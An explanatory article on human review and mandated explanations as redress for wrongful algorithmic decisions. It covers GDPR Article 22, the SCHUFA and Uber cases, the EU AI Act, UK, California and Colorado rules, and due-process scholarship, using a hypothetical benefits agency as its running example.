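# Human review and mandated explanations as redress for harmful algorithmic decisions

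## Automated decisions, the harms they cause and the two usual remedies

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or to help decide, how an organisation treats a person. Benefits agencies use it to assess claims, lenders to score applicants, employers to rank candidates, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The software may apply fixed rules or use a statistical model trained on past cases. Both kinds make mistakes, and the affected person can lose income, credit, work or liberty as a result.

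Redress is whatever puts such a wrong right for that person: reversal of the decision, correction of the record, compensation, or a change that prevents a repeat. Lawmakers have mostly tried to secure it by requiring a person to review the model's output or to explain that output to the official who decides. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes a claim to human judgment as an emerging legal response to machine decisions. European law has adopted this right and American law is moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, though Huq found no jurisdiction that had defined it precisely. Less visible rules matter too, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that existing law already affects whether people stay in a decision process, often badly.

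### One decision, from data to notice

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to help decide 1,000,000 claims a year. The model refuses 100,000 claims, including 20,000 from people who met the conditions for payment. One refusal in five is therefore wrong, although wrongful refusals make up only 2% of all claims.

Every claim goes through the same steps:

1. Data. The claimant fills in a form, and the agency adds records from elsewhere, such as the tax office's figure for income.
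2. Score. The model turns those inputs into a number, here an estimate of how likely it is that the claimant does not qualify.
3. Threshold. The agency compares the score with a cut-off that it chose in advance. It has placed the cut-off so that one claim in ten lies above it.
4. Outcome. A claim above the cut-off fails, and the agency pays nothing.
5. Notice. The agency writes to the claimant, with or without giving reasons.

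The threshold is a policy choice, and nothing in an individual claimant's file helps determine where it should be set. A higher threshold would spare some of the 20,000, but the agency would also pay more people who do not qualify. If the agency bought its model from a supplier, the supplier is the developer, which built the system, and the agency is the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. The deployer's staff can usually change the threshold, but they may know little about how the model produces a score.

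A person can intervene at three points in this sequence. One is review before effect, in which an official looks at the model's output after the score and before the refusal goes out. People often call this a human in the loop, because someone has to act on the output before it becomes a decision. The reviewer is a gatekeeper, like a doctor, judge or loan officer who can accept or reject a model's recommendation. The notes to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a commentary on the EU rules, reproduce a strict example from the EU's 2016 directive on airline passenger records. When software flags a passenger as a possible suspect, someone must review that match individually, by non-automated means, to verify whether the authorities need to act.

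Review on request happens after the notice, and only if the claimant asks for it. Whether the 20,000 reach a reviewer then depends on their contestability, meaning the claimants' practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Someone who cannot understand the letter, or who has already borrowed money and moved on, will not appeal.

In institutional oversight, people supervise the whole sequence. Managers, auditors or a regulator decide whether the agency may use the model at all, on what data, and with what threshold. They do not need to open individual claimants' files, but one change at this level alters the treatment of a million claims.

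When a reviewer checks individual cases, a departure from the model's output is called an override. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of the model's wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and the false-reversal rate, *f*, is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer reverses. If officials check all 100,000 refusals, 20,000 × (1 − *h*) wrong refusals remain, and the officials add 80,000 × *f* mistaken payments. Both rates are zero if officials uphold every refusal. Reversing every refusal gives a perfect hit rate but pays 80,000 people who did not qualify. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for, makes officials more likely to uphold refusals.

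Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no human contributed to it in a way that counts in law. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, argued that a decision issued under a person's name is still solely automated if nobody has actively assessed the computer's result. The standard that separates real review from a formality is now called meaningful human involvement, and it usually requires a reviewer with the competence, information and authority to change the outcome.

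### Four kinds of harm

A wrong refusal can have different causes, which need different remedies. The simplest case is a factual error in one file. For example, the tax office may have attached another person's wages to the claimant's record. The model works as intended, but the input is false. The claimant needs the agency to correct the record, decide the case again and pay the arrears. Other bodies may hold copies of the same error, so those need correcting too. Under the French data law of 1978, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*, a person could demand correction of inaccurate or outdated data, and an organisation had to correct a file on its own initiative once it became aware of an error. It normally also had to notify any third party to whom it had sent the data. The law's rules on correction did not oblige anyone to decide the case again or pay arrears.

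A systematic error comes from the model, its data or its rules, so it recurs in every similar case. If the agency's model treats a month with five weekly pay days as a rise in income, it will misjudge weekly-paid claimants in every such month. An official who notices the error in one claim and reverses that refusal helps only that claimant. The other refusals stand, including those of people who never complained, and the model will produce more the next time a month has five pay days. Redress here means repairing the model and reviewing past decisions to find everyone the error affected.

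Discrimination occurs when a claimant loses out because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, or because of an input that stands in for one, such as a postcode. It is harder for a reviewer to spot in a single file, because the pattern appears only when someone compares groups. Even an accurate prediction can lead to discrimination. Under the U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, a lender could use age in a scoring system if the system was statistically sound, but it could not count an elderly applicant's age against them, however well age predicted default. The Act's remedies differed in kind from correcting a file. Applicants could sue for damages alone or as a class, courts could order compliance, and the Attorney General could sue a lender engaged in a "pattern or practice" of violations.

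The last kind of harm is the failure to consider individual circumstances. It can occur even when the data are accurate, the model performs as intended and no group fares worse than another. Bygrave gives the example of a bank's automated loan service that ignores details of an applicant's life that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better terms. The applicant may even be content with the offer, not knowing what was missing. The remedy is a fresh decision by someone who is free to weigh evidence the form does not ask for.

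Part of this harm may occur even when the decision is correct. Bygrave suggests that in some circumstances merely being judged by a machine can injure a person's dignity. If so, some of the agency's 80,000 rightly refused claimants also have a grievance, although recalculation would not change their result, and a count of wrong refusals will not include them.

### Two remedies, and two audiences for an explanation

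Human review is best suited to harms that are visible in a single case. A competent official with the claimant's papers can notice that the recorded wages are wrong, or learn that the claimant missed an appointment because of illness. Review is less suited to systematic error and discrimination, where it helps only if the reviewers' findings reach someone with the power to change the system.

The other usual remedy is to give the gatekeeper an explanation. The rationale is that an official cannot sensibly disagree with a bare score, but one who can see why the model scored a claim as it did can compare those grounds with the file and override the output where the two do not match. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed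 the outcome.

An explanation for the affected person comes after the decision and is meant to show her what to dispute or what to do differently. "Your recorded income is above the limit" is useful to a claimant, who knows what she earns and can send in payslips. It is of little use to the official, who needs to know where the figure came from and how much it mattered before the letter goes out. An explanation written for the official helps the claimant only if the official acts on it.

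In practice, human review and explanation depend on each other. In 2017 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted guidelines on big data, which *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* reproduces. Under these guidelines, when an algorithmic decision significantly affects someone's rights, a human decision-maker should give that person the reasoning on request and should be free not to rely on the system's recommendation. An official can hardly pass on reasoning they have not understood. Bygrave drew the same inference from EU law in 2000, arguing that if affected people have a right to know the logic of an automated decision, decision-makers must be able to follow that logic and must document it.

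### From credit files to the GDPR

The American laws of the 1970s dealt with the files kept on people and the reasons given for decisions about them. EPIC, a US privacy group, later testified that credit-reporting agencies had kept outdated information and in some cases had given files to the police and to unauthorised people. Public exposure of these practices led to a congressional inquiry and then to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Commenting on the bill that March, the Federal Reserve (1970) said it aimed to protect people from inaccurate or misleading information about their creditworthiness, insurability or employability. The U.S. Congress (1970) included accuracy, relevancy and confidentiality in the Act's statement of purpose. Under the Act, a lender that turned someone down because of a credit report had to name the agency that supplied it, and the agency had to disclose the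 substance of what it held.

In 1976 Congress extended its ban on credit discrimination to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and gave every refused applicant a right to the specific reasons. A lender could send the reasons without being asked, or tell applicants that they had sixty days to request them. Neither Act required the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal.

*France* (Lanna, 2026), a survey of French law on public algorithms, traces the first standards in the field to the country's 1978 data protection law. The Act opened with the principle that data processing must not infringe human identity, the rights of man, privacy or liberties. It barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. Other public bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for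 a decision. The Act also gave everyone the right to "know and to dispute the data and logic" behind results that an organisation used against them.

The French legislators regulated whole systems as well as individual cases. Unless a statute already authorised it, a public body could process personal data automatically only under a formal regulation, adopted after a new national commission had given its reasoned opinion. Private organisations had to declare their processing to the commission before they began. Control over the system as a whole is therefore as old in European data law as the demand for a human decision. The restriction to "solely" automated decisions has since weakened more in France than elsewhere. The Défenseur des droits (2025), the French ombudsman, notes that public agencies there now have duties even when an algorithm only helps to make an individual decision.

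Few countries copied the French rule until the EU did so in its 1995 data protection directive. Article 15 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data". The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Bygrave traces the article to two worries that the European Commission voiced while drafting it. In 1990 the Commission wrote that institutions that base decisions on a person's "data shadow" deprive that person of any influence over those decisions. Two years later it warned that a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

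The Commission's 1990 worry explains why a human seemed the natural answer. A person can listen, consider a fact that nobody foresaw, and answer for the result. Legal systems also already had a procedure for human review, since an appeal against an official's decision had long meant that another official reviewed the file. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the part that dignity played in this branch of European law, and dignity is also a reason to involve a person, whatever the error rates. In 1992 the Commission used lending as an example. A bank could approve loans on the score alone, but where the score was negative it might delay its final answer until staff had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

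The 1992 warning is in tension with that solution because it describes automation bias, a weakness of the people the rule relies on. The drafters took it as a reason to insist on keeping human judgment in the decision, but they did not say how to stop the reviewer from deferring to the machine. The resulting right was also modest. On Bygrave's reading, a person who invoked Article 15 could make the organisation review its criteria critically, but could not make it change them.

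The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable since 2018, carried the rule over as Article 22. Where an organisation makes a solely automated decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. During the negotiations, a committee of the European Parliament proposed covering profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* notes that the final text kept only "solely". Whether Article 22 covers the benefits agency therefore depends on what its officials do between the score and the letter.

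## What the law requires of a human reviewer

### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22 opens with a right carried over from the 1995 directive, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. If the benefits agency sent out all 100,000 refusals straight from its model, all of them would be unlawful unless an exception applied, including the 80,000 that were correct.

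The prohibition applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, health, work or behaviour. The agency's decisions plainly have legal effects, because refusing a benefit claim settles what the state owes the claimant.

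Under the three exceptions in paragraph 2, an organisation may leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A lender might rely on the contract exception. The benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and their consent is a weak basis because they need the money, so in practice the agency would need a statute.

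The paragraph 3 rights to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision apply only under the contract and consent exceptions. A statute that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards, and the Court of Justice held that these must include at least the same three rights. The statute must also require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. These duties concern the whole system, so a person reviewing individual files could not fulfil them.

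Paragraph 4 restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religious belief. These decisions are lawful only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases the organisation needs safeguards. The restriction would apply to an agency that pays disability benefits, since its files contain medical evidence.

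If an official properly reviews a refusal before it takes effect, Article 22 does not apply because the decision is not solely automated. Without that review, the agency needs an exception to Article 22, and a human has to look at the case only if the claimant asks. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

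### When a score is already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* shows why it matters who counts as the decision-maker. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders predictions of whether people will repay. It predicts each person's behaviour from that of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

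If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to question, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA had officially made no decision. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court read "decision" broadly because companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identified whether the score counts as a decision as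 the difficult point in the case, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had doubts because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

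If the benefits agency bought its scores from an outside developer, the ruling could reach the developer as well. An official's signature on each letter would not rule this out if nearly every high score ended in refusal. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a model the agency runs itself. The Court was closing a gap that arises when one company holds the information and another takes the decision, and an agency with its own model does both. Still, the Court's emphasis on how heavily people rely on a score would also be relevant to an in-house system.

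The Court did not say what percentage of refusals officials must uphold before their reliance on the model is strong enough, and a percentage alone would be a poor guide. Officials who never made a mistake would uphold 80% of the agency's refusals, because 80% are correct. If the model were wrong in only one refusal out of a hundred, they would uphold 99%, almost the same as officials who approved every refusal without reading it. A regulator therefore has to find out what the reviewers examined, as well as how often they agreed with the model.

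Other authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to scoring. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 does not specify what human involvement takes a decision outside its scope. European data protection authorities have filled this gap with joint guidelines, revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

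The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has developed this standard further. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the guidelines, research, court decisions and its own staff's experience, and the AP also discussed it with other European authorities. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case warrants it. The AP published its final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert, in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, describes a four-part framework in which assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out.

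An official reviewing a decision needs competence, information and authority, and may lack any one of them. An official who sees only the score and the recorded income cannot discover that the claimant was in hospital. One who has the whole file may still need a manager's consent to pay. Even an official with the full file and the authority to pay may not know what the score measures. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, an American legal publication, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy Article 22.

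These standards describe the reviewer's position and conduct but don't set a minimum share of wrong decisions that the reviewer must correct. An agency could therefore meet them all and still leave most of its 20,000 wrong refusals in place. The Dutch draft comes closest to a test of results, since an assessor who never overrules an algorithm with known errors is presumably not using the authority to overrule when warranted.

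### The Uber decision of August 2026

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about individuals was for a system in which, according to the regulator, nobody reviewed the decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored the driving behaviour and customer ratings of its European drivers. It suspended a driver's account if it detected signs of fraud, which according to Reuters included unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation.

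The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The organisation added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The CNIL says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that it cooperated throughout, including on the checks, the analysis of evidence and the draft decision.

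The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and made public on 21 August. According to the CNIL, the suspensions for suspected fraud and the deactivations for low ratings were automated individual decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these decisions. Reuters reports that this is the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

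Uber rejects both the finding and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also says that its procedures now include human review. It adds that drivers can challenge deactivations (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The Dutch authority accepts that the conduct has stopped. Uber has appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine.

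The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes the fraud suspensions, and PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a total. The fine also does not depend directly on the number of drivers. Under the GDPR it can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this one was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover.

The decision found that Uber broke the law but did not award the drivers any payment for lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The decision also gives little guidance on borderline cases, because the authority found that no human had taken part and so did not have to judge how good a review must be. That question could arise on appeal if Uber shows that employees looked at permanent deactivations before they took effect.

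### Why "solely" rewards a nominal human

The benefits agency can respond to Article 22 in three ways. It can fully automate refusals, but then it needs a statute with safeguards and must provide a human reviewer on request. It can have officials examine every refusal properly. Or it can employ someone to approve the model's refusals and present that person as the decision-maker.

The third option is the cheapest. At thirty seconds each, one official could approve all 100,000 refusals in about 830 hours, roughly half a working year. If the official upheld every refusal, all 20,000 wrong ones would stand, just as they would without the official. But the agency would claim that its decisions were not solely automated. If that claim were correct, the agency would need no authorising statute, and claimants would have no right to human intervention under Article 22.

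Claimants could thus be worse off than under full automation, because they would receive the same refusals from the same model but have fewer rights. An ordinary appeal under benefits law might still be available, but it would also have been available under full automation.

The standard of meaningful involvement is meant to prevent this. An agency that behaved this way would be breaking the law, but that is harder to prove. The letter carries an official's name, and the claimant cannot tell whether that official spent thirty seconds or thirty minutes on the file. A regulator can demand logs, training records and override figures, but only after opening an investigation. Uber's system was comparatively easy to challenge because the regulator found that it had no human reviewer, so there was no review to assess.

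The incentive exists because full obligations apply to decisions made "solely" by a machine and none apply to other decisions, so a small change in staffing has a large legal effect. A legislator can weaken this incentive by defining the human contribution more strictly, by making the organisation prove that it took place, or by extending duties to decisions that a machine merely supports. Newer laws use all of these methods.

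### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle a dispute about the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Currently, a customer can argue that automation is not necessary if an employee could have made the decision. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, the availability of a human alternative would not rule out a fully automated decision.

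AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal for making automated decisions easier. Member states' governments also appear to have resisted it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council had dropped the restructuring of Article 22.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, from the Society for Computers & Law, lists the main changes to the GDPR in that position, and Article 22 is not among them. This suggests that the governments have kept to the March draft, though a summary cannot prove it. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in the Brussels Times,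 reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law.

### European rules with a wider trigger

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used to assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness and job applicants. These duties can apply even if a decision is not "solely" automated, so the benefits agency could not escape them by adding an official to formally approve refusals.

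Article 14 is addressed to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable them to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
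- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the agency, which would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It would also have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presented a serious risk. Neither organisation can secure effective oversight alone, because a well-trained official cannot interpret a score if the developer has provided no means of doing so, and a good interface does not help an official whom the agency has forbidden to override the system.

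Articles 14 and 26 of the Act require a capable overseer, but largely leave organisations to decide how often that person should intervene. The Act does not require anyone to check every decision, with a narrow exception for certain biometric identifications, which two people must verify separately. The two articles also do not entitle a refused claimant to a fresh review.

These duties will also take effect later than planned. *Automated Decisions* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500, explains that an amending regulation postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A company that breaches the provider's or deployer's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever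 is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to public authorities, so the benefits agency might not face one.

The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This covers temporary suspensions like those Uber's software imposed on workers suspected of fraud, and a platform cannot avoid the requirement by getting the worker's consent. The same article requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, including changing the system or stopping its use where appropriate.

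The people in charge of this oversight must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The Directive also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job. Article 22 contains no comparable protection, although a reviewer who fears for her position may never use her formal authority.

Under Article 11 of the Directive, a worker can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and workers' protection in practice will depend on those national measures.

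### The United Kingdom's looser regime

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the law firm Dechert in *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the change allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they involve specially protected data such as health records.

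The Act moves human review from before the decision to after it. An organisation that takes a significant decision by machine must inform the person affected, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask and allow them to contest the result. A British agency with the same model could send out many of its refusals without a human reviewing them first, as long as these safeguards were in place.

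UK law is stricter than EU law in one respect. Its statute defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, a standard that European regulators set out in guidance. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. But the UK has dropped the full prohibition on solely automated decisions for most data, so organisations have less to gain from adding a nominal reviewer. An organisation that admits to full automation must give notice and provide for review, but it no longer has to meet one of the EU's three exceptions.

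The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has been working out what this means for recruitment. It consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, after employers told it about the systems they use. Dechert reports that the ICO found a need for more consistent human involvement and better monitoring for bias. The ICO expects employers to be careful about letting a tool make the final decision rather than only analyse candidates' data, and it wants regular testing and monthly reviews for bias.

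### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the states have taken different approaches. California regulates automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy law, which covers businesses but not public agencies. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Legal 500 lists employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare as the areas covered.

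California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as a human decision-maker, a reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A business can therefore still avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, but a person who merely clicks "approve" does not qualify. Consumers can opt out of covered uses, though a business may avoid some opt-out duties by offering an appeal to a qualified human. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

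Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law for workplaces, Senate Bill 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work products or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

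This structure removes much of the incentive to add a nominal human reviewer. An employer that adds someone to approve dismissals moves from the first level to the second, where that person has to find supporting evidence. Once someone shows that an automated system contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. The weak point is that the statute does not define "primarily".

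The law's sanctions are modest compared with the GDPR's. The state's labor commissioner can investigate, issue citations and go to court, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can also sue for injunctions and punitive damages. Another article in the National Law Review criticises the law for not giving workers a right to sue for lost wages or emotional distress. It notes that employees can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but this is a poor substitute for compensation when someone has lost a job. The law also excludes gig workers, so it would not help a California driver in the position of Uber's French drivers.

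Colorado has the widest trigger of the three American rules. Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law. From 1 January 2027, it covers technology that "materially" influences consequential decisions. The deployer must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Affected consumers can ask for access to certain personal data, correction of inaccuracies, and meaningful human review and reconsideration. Developers must give deployers technical documentation that covers known limitations and appropriate human review.

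Colorado's right to review applies only to the extent "commercially reasonable". A company could argue that reviewing a small loan would cost more than the loan is worth, or that it cannot afford to reconsider thousands of refusals. The qualification may therefore weaken the right most in high-volume systems, where a single fault can affect the most people. Its effect will depend largely on how the state's regulators and courts interpret the phrase.

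Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law for now. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice intervened in a lawsuit against the original version. On 27 April the court entered an order agreed between the parties. It bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement action over violations of either version during a period that ends 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to file that request, and the state had scheduled a public hearing on the regulations for 26 October.

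Legal 500 points out that the order does not invalidate the statute. Companies will still owe reviews from 1 January 2027 unless something else changes. But if the court has not ruled by then, a consumer who is denied a review in January may have a right that the attorney general cannot enforce.

| Rule | Trigger | When the human acts | What the human must be able to do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
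| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before effect, to avoid the prohibition; on request, where an exception applies | Assess all relevant data and change the decision | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Use of a high-risk AI system, even if a person takes the final decision | While the system is in use; no general duty to review each case | Understand, monitor, disregard, override, reverse or stop | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
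| Platform Work Directive Articles 10 and 11 (transposition due 2 December 2026) | Automated systems that take or support decisions about platform workers | Before an account restriction; on request afterwards; in regular evaluations | Override decisions without risk of dismissal or other punishment | Penalties under national law |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually on request, after the decision | Consider the person's representations and change the outcome | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
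| California rules on automated decision-making technology (1 January 2027 for existing uses) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before the decision, to fall outside the rules; on appeal, in place of some opt-outs | Understand the output, weigh other information and change the decision | Penalties that the privacy agency or attorney general can seek |
| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Sole or primary reliance on an automated system for discipline or dismissal | Before the employer uses the output | Corroborate the output from evidence, or reject it | $500 per violation; injunctions and punitive damages in prosecutors' actions |
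| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | Carry out a meaningful review and reconsider the decision | Action by the attorney general, which a court order currently bars |

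## The case for keeping a human decision-maker

Legislators have required human involvement but said less about its purpose. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, observe that the GDPR and the AI Act protect people's ability to contest a decision without stating why it matters. Scholars have offered several reasons. Some support having an official check a refusal before it goes out, and others support having someone listen to the affected person afterwards. Only some of these reasons depend on the reviewer catching the model's mistakes.

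### Due process and the right to be heard

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The ruling rested on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron examines what happens to that guarantee when software makes the decision.

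Her argument begins with a distinction in American administrative law. An agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and an opportunity to be heard, while an agency that makes a general rule doesn't have to hold individual hearings but must let the public take part in writing the rule. Automated systems do both tasks without the safeguards of either. Programmers often alter a rule when they turn it into code, and the software then applies the altered rule to people who had no chance to comment on it. If the state still owes those people a fair procedure, it has to restore the safeguards that automation removed.

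A hearing before a human officer is part of the remedy, but Citron doubts that it is enough. Vague letters deter some claimants from asking for a hearing and leave others unsure what to argue, and automation bias may lead the officer to accept the computer's decision. Public benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so an officer had nothing to check a result against.

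An expert could examine the software, but under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh costs and benefits to decide how much procedure the state owes. Suppose an expert's analysis of the benefits agency's model cost as much as 50 successful claims are worth. No single hearing could justify the expense, but if the analysis exposed a fault behind just 1% of the 20,000 wrong refusals, it would correct 200 claims, and their value would be four times the cost of the analysis. Citron therefore wants to replace part of the traditional hearing with an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one.

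This argument supports being heard more than it supports human decisions as such. But Citron also warns that automation can change which policies agencies choose. Policies that leave room for discretion are harder to code, so agencies may abandon them. A legal services worker she cites said that technology specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

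### Individual justice and the missing field

Discretion matters most to people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) describes a value he calls individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can only generalise from earlier cases, and Binns argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice in a meaningful way. Geddes (2022) makes a similar argument about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. Predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally drawn its authority from careful evaluation of the individual.

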